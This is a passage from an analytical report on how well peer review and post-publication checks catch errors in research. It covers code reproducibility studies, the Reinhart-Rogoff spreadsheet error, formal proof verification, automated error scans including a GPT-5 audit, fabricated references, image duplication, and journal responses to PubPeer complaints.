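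Reviewers cite time pressure and custom as reasons for not checking code. In a survey of 452 professors in the United States and India by Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2025), *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, an engineer who reviews for conferences attributed an unwillingness to run code to time pressure. Only about 5% of the professors invited to the survey replied, and they were probably more interested in the subject than most. Most of the reviewers interviewed for *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US* had never asked authors for code or data, because the conferences did not require it. They read the methods section and asked about anything unclear.

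*Let referees see the data* (2016), an editorial in *Scientific Data*, says that the journal's reviewers assess data promptly and without unreasonable burden. But that journal publishes descriptions of datasets, and its reviewers mainly have to decide whether they would use the data themselves. Reviewers at other journals also have to judge a paper's claims in the same few hours.

### What a checklist verifies

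NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility, ethics and similar matters, which it publishes with the paper. According to the copy in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "NA" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. The conference desk-rejects papers without a checklist, and reviewers treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation.

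Nobody has to test the answers, though. An author who answers "yes" names the section that contains the relevant material, and a reviewer can confirm that the section exists without running anything. "No" is acceptable with a reason, for example that error bars would take too much computing. In 2024 NeurIPS tried out a language model as an assistant for authors. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces its instructions, which were to find discrepancies between each answer and the paper, so even a perfect assistant would only compare the answers with the paper's text.

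Checklists and code policies may lead authors to publish more code, but authors add much of it after the reviewers have finished. At ICML in 2019, 43% of accepted papers had code at submission and 64% had it by the final version.

### When someone runs the code

In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2021) ran more than 9,000 files written in the statistical language R from Harvard Dataverse, a public archive where researchers deposit the material behind their papers. On a clean system, without the original author's settings, 74% of the files crashed. After a program repaired common faults, such as file paths that existed only on the author's computer, 56% still crashed. The study did not test whether the files that ran produced the same numbers as the papers.

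Jupyter notebooks store code together with its original output, so Samuel and Mietchen (2022), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, could rerun the code and compare the results. They started with 9,625 notebooks linked to biomedical papers. Of these, 8,160 used Python, and 4,169 of those listed the other software they needed in a standard file. That software could still be installed for 2,684 notebooks. Only 396 of these ran without an error, and 245 gave the same results as the original, which is 9% of the notebooks they ran and 2.5% of those they started with.

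Both studies ran the code automatically. A person could have fixed many of the crashes in minutes, and software that worked when the authors wrote the paper may have changed since. The low success rates are therefore poor evidence that the results were wrong, but they suggest that a reviewer who tried to run the code would usually get an error.

Reviewers often have no data or code files to open. *Science* has required authors since 2011 to share their data and code on request. Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018), in *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, tested that policy on 204 articles. Only 24 linked to the material, so the team requested it for the other 180. About a quarter of the authors contacted never replied, and others asked for reasons or made promises they did not keep, according to *Replicability or reproducibility*, a later paper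 on computational neuroscience. The team obtained material for 44% of the articles and estimated that it could reproduce the findings of 26%. In medicine, *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* reports that 22 of 118 authors asked for data and code sent some or all of the data.

Reproduction succeeds much more often at journals that require authors to share data and code. Brodeur and colleagues, in *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (2026), organised teams to reanalyse 110 articles that 12 leading journals had published in 2022 and 2023. All 12 had this requirement, and most employed a data editor to enforce it. The teams reproduced the published results 85% of the time. They fixed file paths and installed missing packages themselves, and did not count these faults as failures.

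Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility in Management Science*, recruited more than 700 volunteers to try to reproduce results published in *Management Science*, which had made sharing data and code compulsory in 2019. The volunteers assessed 419 articles covered by the new rule. They could reproduce all or most of the results in 68% of these articles, and in 95% of those for which they could get the data and run the software. Before 2019, only 12% of authors had supplied any material.

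| Team | What they ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trisovic and colleagues | over 9,000 R files, automatically | 26% ran, or 44% after automatic repairs |
| Samuel and Mietchen | 2,684 notebooks, automatically | 15% ran, 9% gave identical results |
| Stodden and colleagues | 204 *Science* articles, by hand | 26% reproducible (estimate) |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 110 economics and political science articles, by hand | 85% reproducible |
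| Fišar and colleagues | 419 *Management Science* articles, by hand | 68% reproducible, at least largely |

These rates cannot be used to compare the quality of the fields, because the teams applied different tests. Most of the variation probably comes from whether a journal required the material and whether someone was there to repair small faults. Brodeur and colleagues also describe their sample as selective and say their rate may be an optimistic upper bound.

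The main obstacle to reproducing articles in *Management Science* was access to data, which more reviewing hours would not fix. Of the 136 articles that volunteers could not reproduce, 88% failed at least partly because the volunteer could not get the data, which a company had usually sold under licence or supplied in confidence. Missing code affected 13%, and only 4% had code that ran but gave different results.

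People who run code also agree with one another more than people who judge papers do. When two volunteers checked the same *Management Science* article, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was at least largely reproducible. If each of them passed about two-thirds of articles, their kappa was about 0.7, roughly twice that of the two NeurIPS committees.

But an analysis can be reproducible and wrong. Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of the 110 articles they checked, most of which had given the same numbers when rerun. Some authors had duplicated many observations, mislabelled which cases received the treatment, or used a different statistical model from the one they described. Not all of these errors changed the conclusions. Checkers can find such mistakes only by reading the code. The true share is probably higher than a quarter, because many authors had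 left out the raw data and the code that cleaned them.

### Five missing countries

The best-known error of this kind was in the spreadsheet for *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. They reported that advanced economies grew much more slowly when public debt exceeded 90% of GDP, with average growth of −0.1% a year. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the paper to argue for cutting public spending.

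Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a course and could not get the published numbers from public data. He asked for the working file, and Reinhart sent him the spreadsheet. The formula for the average covered 15 rows instead of 20, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Herndon published the finding in April 2013 with two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin.

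The formula averaged these seven countries:

| Country | Years with debt above 90% | Average growth in those years |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 19 | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | 1 | −7.9% (miscopied from −7.6%) |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% |
| United States | 4 | −2.0% |

The last column adds up to −0.5, and dividing by seven gives −0.1%. Of the five missing countries, only Belgium had high-debt years in the spreadsheet's data. It had 25, with average growth of 2.6%. Including Belgium raises the average to about 0.3%.

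The spreadsheet error was the smaller part of the problem. Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out 14 high-debt years just after the Second World War in Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and they gave each country equal weight, so one terrible year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain. Herndon, Ash and Pollin restored the missing years, weighted every year equally, and found average growth of 2.2% at high debt. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended their weighting, and pointed out that growth was still lower at high debt than at low debt.

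Anyone who clicked on the cell would have seen that the formula stopped five rows early. Rerunning the file would not have revealed the error, because it gave the published figure every time. The paper also skipped ordinary refereeing because it appeared in the *American Economic Review*'s annual volume of conference papers, but a referee would not normally have seen the spreadsheet anyway.

### Checking before publication

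The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes that journal and several others, had asked authors for data and code since 2004. But Fišar and colleagues cite a check of 39 of the journal's articles from 2006 to 2008, only 20 of which had a complete archive. In 2018 the association appointed Lars Vilhuber as its first data editor, and his laboratory at Cornell University now handles about 400 articles a year.

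The check comes after the referees have finished. Once an editor conditionally accepts a paper, the authors send in all their programs, including those that turn the raw data into the data they analysed, as the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires. Vilhuber's staff run the programs, compare the output with the paper and write a report. The authors then correct their files before the journal gives final acceptance.

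Students do nearly all of this work. The AEA Data Editor reports that 201 undergraduates have taken part, many of them from outside economics, and that each received about 20 hours of training. Seven graduate students and three recent graduates have worked with them. The laboratory has received 2,791 manuscripts, so the undergraduates' training comes to about an hour and a half per manuscript. The association pays the students, and Cornell contributes tuition waivers and computing time. The data editor expects the association to cut the budget.

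The laboratory has written 4,470 reports on those manuscripts, or 1.6 each. That average means fewer than 60% needed a second report, since some went through three or more rounds. A second report doesn't mean the results were wrong. The economist Arthur Seibold, whose paper the *American Economic Review* published in 2021, had to revise his files because some required items were missing. He had already found a small error in his results while preparing the files, and told the editor. The check added about six months, from conditional acceptance in June 2020 to final acceptance in December. It was incomplete because he had used confidential records from the German state pension fund, so Vilhuber's staff could only inspect the files by eye.

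Few journals check that a paper's code reproduces its results. Among the 25 top-ranked economics journals that Fišar and colleagues looked at, 17 required authors to share data and code, and six had an editor to enforce this. At *Management Science*, volunteer editors check that the files are complete and, where possible, that the code runs, but they do not compare its output with the paper. In psychology, *Assessing computational reproducibility in Behavior Research Methods* reports that *Psychological Science* has recently appointed editors who can rerun an analysis and award a badge if the results match.

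### What such checks would cost

Vilhuber's laboratory counts reports instead of hours, so the best figures for time come from *Management Science*. The volunteers there spent a median of 4 hours and, across 753 reports, an average of about 8.6. Some gave up early because they could not get the data, so a complete check probably takes longer. Applied to the reviewing totals for journals and for NeurIPS, those hours give:

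| Papers checked | Reviewing hours now | Added at 4 hours a paper | Added at 8.6 hours a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All NeurIPS 2026 submissions | 184,000 | 123,000 (67%) | 264,000 (143%) |
| Only accepted ones, if NeurIPS accepts a quarter | 184,000 | 31,000 (17%) | 66,000 (36%) |
| All journal articles published in 2020 | 131 million | 19 million (14%) | 40 million (31%) |

The last row is too high, because many articles contain no computation. Checking papers only after acceptance, as the AEA does, costs about a quarter as much as checking every submission, but it means that referees judge results nobody has rerun.

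This work also draws on a different supply of labour. Premise 2 of the bottleneck argument is that nobody can quickly expand the supply of expert time, but an undergraduate can learn to run a replication package in 20 hours. Experienced researchers are volunteering too. By late 2025, more than 3,500 researchers had reworked published papers at 80 one-day events held by Brodeur's organisation, the Institute for Replication. Money and access to data seem to limit this part of reviewing more than expertise does.

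That is less true of the deeper checks that find coding errors and test whether a result survives reasonable changes to the analysis. Brodeur's teams worked on each paper for an average of 13 days. If only one person worked eight hours on each of those days, that is 104 hours a paper. Doing this for every journal article would take more than three times as many hours as all current reviewing. Expertise also mattered, since more experienced teams found that fewer results held up.

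Checking a machine learning paper can also take a lot of computing, because repeating an experiment may mean training a large model again. Incomplete documentation is another obstacle. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* cites an assessment of 325 papers from two AI conferences, none of which documented its method, data and experiments well enough to count as fully reproducible.

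### Proofs

Mathematicians need no data or laboratory to check a proof, so a referee could in principle verify every line, but referees of long papers often check selectively. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson wrote in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2008 that many of them read the introduction and the theorems, glance at the proofs, and recommend publication if everything seems in order.

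Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described an error in one of his own papers. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars from 1993 onwards, and other mathematicians had built on it. In 1999 or 2000, Voevodsky himself discovered that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. A weaker lemma turned out to be enough, and he published the correction in 2006. He thought that people hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust the author and the argument resembles others they know to be correct.

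Selective checking can be careful, because a referee who knows the field can concentrate on the steps most likely to fail and test whether the theorem agrees with known special cases. But it works badly for proofs with a very large number of similar steps, any of which could be wrong.

The Kepler conjecture is the standard example. In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than grocers stack oranges, an arrangement that fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. Hales reduced the infinitely many possible packings to about 5,000 local arrangements, then used a computer to solve around 100,000 optimisation problems that ruled out any denser packing.

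The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, to review Hales's proof. After four years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that they never would, because they had "run out of energy". The journal published a shortened version in 2005 and adopted a policy that referees would examine the human part of computer-assisted proofs in the usual way, but might not check the computer part line by line.

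Hales had by then decided to have a computer check the whole proof. He started the Flyspeck project in 2003 to rewrite it for proof assistants, programs that accept a step only if it follows from the axioms by fixed logical rules. He expected this to take about twenty years of one person's work. He and his collaborators finished in August 2014 and published the result in 2017 with 22 authors. They also listed errors in the original text, none of which invalidated the proof. Verifying one group of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

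People still have to check that the definitions and final statement of a formal proof express the intended theorem, even when AI wrote the proof. For Flyspeck, the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture, that meant reading a few pages of definitions instead of 250 pages of argument and 3 gigabytes of files.

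## How many errors remain in published papers

Reviewers seldom rerun the code or check every line of a proof, so some errors get published. Researchers have scanned thousands of published papers and found errors in anywhere from well under 1% to 99% of them. The range is so wide mainly because the scans look for different things.

A slip, such as a mistyped number or a pointer to the wrong table, does not change a paper's findings. Other honest mistakes are so serious that correcting them invalidates the main conclusion. Fabrication means inventing or altering data, images or the whole study.

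Most scans can detect numbers in a paper that don't fit together, but they can't show how the mismatch arose or whether the paper's conclusion depends on it. The researchers who run the scans usually point this out, but people who cite their results tend to leave out the caution and report a rate of suspicious numbers as a rate of wrong conclusions, or even of fraud.

### Numbers that don't fit together

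Psychologists usually report a statistical test in a fixed form, such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Anyone can recalculate it from the test statistic (2.0) and the degrees of freedom (28, which reflects the sample size). A free program called statcheck extracts such results from an article, recalculates each p-value and flags any that doesn't match. A mismatch is "gross" if the printed and recalculated values fall on opposite sides of .05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

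Statcheck allows for rounding. A test statistic of exactly 2.0 would give p = .055 here, which contradicts "p < .05". But the authors may have rounded to 2.0 from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, which gives p-values from .0613 down to .0498. Some of that range is below .05, so statcheck accepts the result.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program on 30,717 articles, and it could read 258,105 results from 16,695 of them. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* reports that in this study 49.6% of the articles with readable results had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% had at least one gross inconsistency. Only 9.7% of the p-values were inconsistent, and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. The rates per article are much higher because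 the typical article contained 11 tests. If each test had a 1.4% chance of a gross inconsistency, about 14% of such articles would have at least one.

The paper on master's theses describes the 12.9% as articles with an error that changes the statistical conclusion. Nuijten and colleagues wrote only that the inconsistency may have affected the conclusion. If the test statistic was mistyped, the p-value and the conclusion are both right, and it is often impossible to tell which number is wrong without the raw data. Even a wrong p-value may belong to a minor test. However, gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant, which suggests that authors are less likely to notice mistakes in their favour, or that some round p-values down.

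Nuijten's team also compared statcheck with an earlier hand check of 49 articles. The program read 775 of the 1,148 p-values found by hand, and missed most results in tables. It flagged 56 as inconsistent. Eleven of these were p-values printed as ".000", which the hand check had accepted, and another eleven were adjusted for multiple testing, an adjustment that statcheck ignores. At most 34 of the 56 flags (61%) were therefore mismatches by the hand-check standard, or 76% without the ".000" cases. Agreement on gross inconsistencies was better, at 0.89 where 1 would be perfect, but the program had flagged only eight.

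The error rate also depends on which articles are checked. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science*, an earlier automated scan of about 430 articles, found an inconsistent p-value in 63.0% of them and a grossly inconsistent one in 20.5%.

The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers published in 2016, checks whether a reported average is possible, using only the average and the sample size. It works when every answer is a whole number, such as a rating from 1 to 7. Suppose a paper reports that 12 people gave an average rating of 3.45. Their ratings must add up to a whole number, but 12 × 3.45 = 41.4. The nearest possible totals, 41 and 42, give averages of 3.42 and 3.50, so 12 ratings cannot average 3.45.

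This can be a false alarm. If one of 12 people skipped the question, the other 11 ratings could add up to 38 and average 3.45, and the paper's only fault would be not mentioning the missing answer. The test also weakens as samples grow. With 12 people, only 12 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so the test would catch 88% of random typing errors in the decimals. With 100 people or more, every pair can occur and the test catches nothing. Brown and Heathers could apply it to 71 psychology articles, and about half contained at least one impossible average. Nine teams sent their data, and Brown and Heathers confirmed at least one reporting error in each case.

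### Language models as auditors

A language model can look for contradictions anywhere in a paper. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*). The model first listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. In a second pass, it discarded likely false alarms and marked the mistakes that could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader.

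It found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most of them slips, and at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers. It marked at least one mistake as potentially substantive in about 27% of all the papers (23.8% at ICLR, 30.8% at NeurIPS and 36.0% at TMLR).

The errors classed as "potentially substantive" vary widely in severity. One paper overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold, which might mislead readers but need not affect the results. In another, a single invalid step in a proof invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. A third paper's theorem was false, and the human checker gave a counterexample with two tiny graphs.

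Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand all 316 flags the model raised in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Some of the unconfirmed flags came from errors in converting the file to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, so the model flagged a correct formula as wrong. The model had flagged at least one mistake as substantive in each of the 60 papers, so its precision on papers without such a flag is unknown. To measure how many mistakes the model misses, the team inserted 90 into copies of their own papers, and the model found 60% of them on average.

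The average number of mistakes a model found in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the rise, because the average also rose when the model read only the first ten pages. Hastier writing could explain it, as could denser papers with more formulas. In psychology, the share of inconsistent p-values detected by statcheck was stable or falling up to 2013.

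Models also miss some kinds of error more than others. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran them through leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. An audit like the one of AI papers is therefore a poor way to find what authors leave out, such as participants they excluded. Litvak did not count false positives, so an editor who pooled every system's output might have to read many false alarms to find the 93.

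### References to papers that don't exist

Invented references are easier to confirm than other errors, so researchers can check many more papers for them. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computer science, published between January 2023 and March 2026. The results appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026, and Business News This Week published the university's account of them as *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026).

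The program checked the 21.6 million references that had a digital object identifier, the permanent code that publishers attach to a paper. It classified 1,135 references in 619 papers as fabricated because it could not find the cited title in online databases. Two experts checked a random 400 of these and confirmed 85.8%. The share of affected papers rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 15.4 in 2025 and 23.0, or one paper in 435, in the first quarter of 2026. More than a third of the fabricated references were in 27 papers.

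Earlier in the year, the same group audited 2.5 million medical papers and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. According to beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, which reprints part of the text, the affected share rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The program's precision was 91% on 500 checked entries, but the team did not measure how many invented references it missed.

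The *PNAS* audit probably missed many invented references in computer science. It found them in 0.11% of computer science papers, while the analysis that Nature described found possible ones in 2.6% of papers from three conferences in 2025. Part of the gap arises because the audit's figure covers three years, while the conference figure covers only the worst of them. The conference analysis also counted references that were only potentially invented. But the audit skipped every reference without an identifier, and an invented reference may well have none.

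Language models are the most likely cause of the increase. The medical figures were flat through 2023 and began to climb in mid-2024. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* notes that a paper usually takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so text written with the chatbots of 2023 would have appeared around mid-2024. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), a Polish news report, cautions that the *PNAS* audit cannot show that AI produced all the references. Paper mills may also have contributed.

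In these audits, "fabricated" describes the references, not the papers' data. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, Topaz said that 91% of the affected medical papers had only one or two, and that many of these were probably honest mistakes. In one paper, however, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be invented.

| Automated method | Share of papers flagged | Flags that people confirmed |
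|---|---|---|
| statcheck, psychology | 49.6% with any mismatch, 12.9% with a gross one | at most 61%, or 76% without ".000" |
| GPT-5 audit, machine learning | 99.2% with any mistake, about 27% with a potentially substantive one | 83.2% of 316 |
| Reference audit, science and engineering | 0.12% | 85.8% of 400 |
| Reference audit, medicine | 0.11% | 91% of 500 |

### Signs of fabricated data

Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, checked 20,621 papers by eye for evidence of altered data. The papers came from 40 journals, were published between 1995 and 2014, and mentioned the Western blot, a laboratory method that shows proteins as dark bands in a picture. In 782 of them (3.8%), the same image appeared as the result of different experiments.

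Bik and colleagues sorted these papers by how likely the duplication was to be accidental. Of these, 230 used an identical image twice, which can easily happen when someone assembles a figure. In 356, one copy was shifted, rotated or reversed. In the other 196, someone had altered the image itself, for example by copying single bands within it. This last group is about 1% of the sample, and adding the second group raises the share to 2.7%. The 3.8% total includes the probable accidents, so it is not a rate of image fraud. The researchers say they could not establish intent for any of the three groups.

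The rates varied from 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspects images before publication, to 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* lists rates from 6.1% to over 25% for particular journals and topics, and found problems in 40% of the animal studies it examined, all of one type of stroke. Researchers often choose a journal or topic to scan because they already suspect problems there, so these figures can't be averaged into a rate for biomedicine.

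Clinical trials can be checked another way, because randomly assigned groups of patients should differ in age, weight and so on only as much as chance produces. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and journal editor, looked for trials whose groups were too alike or too different. His analysis of one researcher's trials led to an investigation and the retraction of 172 papers. His later paper, *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied the method to 5,087 published trials, mostly in anaesthesiology, and found more signs of non-randomness than expected. Misprinted figures can also produce these signs. *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs* used the same kind of check on spinal trials and found no sign of a widespread problem.

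Carlisle examined 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020, and requested individual patient records for many of them. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports that he found false data in 73 (14%) and considered 43 (8%) so flawed that he called them "zombie" trials.

Other writers give much higher numbers for the same work. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* states that 44% of the submitted trials were based on false data and 26% were entirely fabricated. These percentages apply only to the trials for which Carlisle had patients' records. He found 73 trials with false data in all, so he had records for at most about 165 trials (73 ÷ 0.44), less than a third of the total. John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of research, puts the zombie trials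 at 30% to 40% in *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science*, and describes them as "entirely messed up or clearly fraudulent". Published estimates of the share of zombie trials are therefore 8%, 26% or 30–40%, and the term can mean either fatally flawed or fabricated.

The true rate among submissions to *Anaesthesia* probably lies between 8% and 26%. The lower figure includes trials whose records Carlisle never saw, and he would have missed most false data in those. The higher figure is too high if he asked for records mainly when a trial looked suspicious. Both are rates for submissions, many of which the journal could reject, and both depend on one editor's judgment.

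Even a minority of untrustworthy trials can change medical advice, because evidence reviews combine the results of many trials. The paper on women's health describes a check of 374 trials in 18 reviews published by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. The assessors would have excluded 95 of the trials, which would have changed 14 of the reviews and made an important difference to the conclusions or implications of six. *Cochrane*, an article on the organisation's methods, describes a review that had found that high doses of the drug mannitol reduced deaths after head injury. Its authors rewrote it after investigators could not confirm that three of the trials had taken place.

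### Organised fake papers

Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, found that the number of suspected paper-mill products doubled every 1.5 years, while the whole literature doubled every 15, according to a daily.dev summary of the same title. At those rates, the share of suspected paper-mill products in the literature would multiply by about 1.5 each year, and by ten in five and a half years. The researchers also found that 0.25% of the editors at *PLOS ONE* had handled 30.2% of the articles it retracted, so a small number of people may handle much of the fraudulent work.

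The growth rate is less certain than it looks, because a paper counts as suspected only after someone notices a problem with it. If more people search each year, the count can rise even when the number of fakes doesn't. The rate also can't continue for long, since fakes would soon outnumber all other papers.

The share of fakes is harder to estimate than their growth. Academic Jobs, a careers site, reports that a machine-learning tool flagged nearly 10% of 2.6 million cancer papers because they resembled retracted paper-mill products. Turning such a figure into a rate requires the tool's error rates:

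true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the tool caught 90% of fakes, wrongly flagged 5% of genuine papers and flagged 10% of papers overall, about 6% of all papers would be fake. If it wrongly flagged 9% of genuine papers instead, only about 1% would be fake.

### Retractions as a floor

Journals retract far fewer papers than these scans identify. Bik and colleagues noted that in May 2016, PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, listed 4,160 retracted publications among more than 24 million, or 0.017%. Altered images alone affected about 1% of the papers in their sample, more than fifty times that share. GIJN's *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research* puts total retractions at about 55,000, while people who screen the literature think there may be several hundred thousand fake papers.

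A journal retracts a paper only if somebody finds the problem, reports it and persuades the editors to act, and most papers never get that scrutiny. Journals had retracted two of the 619 papers with invented references by the time of the *PNAS* audit. Retraction would often be too severe for a single bad reference, but journals also rarely retract papers for honest errors that matter. Most retractions follow misconduct, so the retraction rate is an even poorer guide to honest errors than to fraud.

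### How many papers reach a wrong conclusion

No study has measured the share of papers whose main conclusion would change if someone corrected every error. A rough range is possible for three fields, using this section's scans and the coding errors that Brodeur's teams found in about a quarter of the economics and political science articles they reanalysed. It requires these assumptions:

1. Each sample is typical of its field.
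2. The flagged errors are real at about the rate people confirmed. For the GPT-5 audit, about 83% of flags were genuine mistakes, and human checkers agreed that 62 of the 76 genuine mistakes it had marked as substantive deserved that label. Together these reduce the 27% of papers to about 18%. The psychology figure has no such correction, because the hand check covered only eight gross inconsistencies.
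3. Between a tenth and a half of these errors change the paper's main conclusion. This is a guess, since none of the studies measured it.
4. Errors that the method missed, and errors of other kinds, don't count.

| Field and kind of error | Papers with a potentially serious error | If a tenth change the conclusion | If half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, gross p-value mismatch | 12.9% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
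| Machine learning, substantive mistake | about 18% | 1.8% | 9% |
| Economics and political science, coding error | about 25% | 2.5% | 12.5% |

The estimates therefore range from about 1% to 13%, and the third assumption accounts for most of that spread. The fourth makes the estimates too low, because a psychology paper can also have coding errors, and none of these methods detects a badly designed experiment. At the machine learning rates, an error would undermine a main conclusion in about 100 to 500 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Most other fields have no comparable figures for the first column of numbers, so there is not enough data to estimate a rate for science as a whole.

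## Checking after publication: PubPeer, data sleuths and retractions

Readers can still find mistakes in a paper after a journal publishes it. If this post-publication review caught most of the errors that referees miss, a shortage of referees would matter much less. How well it works depends on how many people look for errors and on what journals do when someone reports one.

### From a complaint to a correction

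A reader who spots a problem can write to the journal or to the authors' university. Many instead post on PubPeer, a website that opened in October 2012 and lets people comment on any paper, anonymously if they wish. PubPeer asks commenters to stick to facts, logic and publicly verifiable information. It alerts authors to comments on their papers. Its moderators don't judge whether a comment is scientifically correct.

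The journal's editors then decide whether to act. They normally ask the authors for an explanation and the original data. If they suspect misconduct, they may also contact the authors' university, which can inspect its employees' records. Afterwards, the journal can publish a correction (an erratum), an expression of concern (a warning to readers that the editors have doubts) or a retraction, or it can do nothing.

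Journals often take no public action on papers criticised on PubPeer. *How do journals deal with problematic articles* (Ortega and Delgado-Quirós, 2023) followed 14,290 papers that PubPeer users had criticised for anything from honest mistakes to fabricated data, and found that journals had published a notice about only 21.5% of them. When journals did act, an erratum came 296 days after the PubPeer comment and a retraction 541 days after it. More recent PubPeer statistics on 20,784 retracted papers give a median of 10 months between first comment and retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026). These delays cover only complaints that led to a notice, so they don't measure how long the others have waited.

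The 21.5% may be too low. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós collected their comments in 2019 and 2020, and journals have probably acted on some of the papers since. Extrapolating the trend in older papers, they estimated that the share would reach 34% for papers published in 2019. Some complaints are also wrong, but if a third were baseless and journals had acted only on the sound ones, the share would still be only 32% (3,070 of about 9,530).

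Other studies found much higher rates when someone with authority had already confirmed the problem. Every row of this table except the last comes from Ortega and Delgado-Quirós's paper, which compares its result with earlier ones.

| Papers with a reported problem | What journals did |
|---|---|
| Criticised on PubPeer (14,290 papers) | notice for 21.5% |
| Reported anonymously to a blog | corrected or retracted 23% |
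| Altered images, found by inspection | retracted about 10% |
| Misconduct in US government reports, 2007 study | notice for 83% |
| Confirmed fraud, 2013 study (174 papers) | notice for 73% |
| Reported by one speaker at a 2026 conference (25 papers) | notice for 84% after 2.5 years |

Even after an official finding of misconduct, journals left between a sixth and a quarter of the papers unmarked. The last row comes from conference notes in Science Integrity Digest (2026), the website of the image investigator Elisabeth Bik. The speaker had reported 25 papers. Journals retracted 19 of them, ten within a year, corrected one and published an expression of concern about another. That is a good result, but people who report papers to journals and follow them up for years probably choose their strongest cases. Some editors had replied only that the authors denied the problem.

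Publicity seems to help get papers corrected or retracted. Paul Brookes, the biologist whose blog is in the second row, compared papers whose problems had appeared online with others whose problems had stayed private. In *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature*, he reports that the public group had more corrections and retractions. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as their publishers.

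The publisher also makes a difference. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry* published notices about 38% of its criticised papers, and *Oncotarget*, a cancer journal, about 13%. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) examined a field of molecular biology with many suspect papers. Its figures imply about one retracted paper for every three with comments across the field, but the publisher MDPI had 4 retracted papers and 113 with comments. MDPI's papers may have attracted milder criticism, but a gap that large suggests that the chance of retraction depends partly on where a paper appeared.

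### What the retraction totals count

Most retraction statistics come from Retraction Watch, a blog that the science journalists Ivan Oransky and Adam Marcus started in 2010. It published its database in 2018 with more than 18,000 entries (Taylor, *Retraction Watch Launches Its Database of Papers*). The database now has over 64,000 (Bradford, *Rising Retraction Rates*), though some are corrections, expressions of concern or papers that journals later reinstated.

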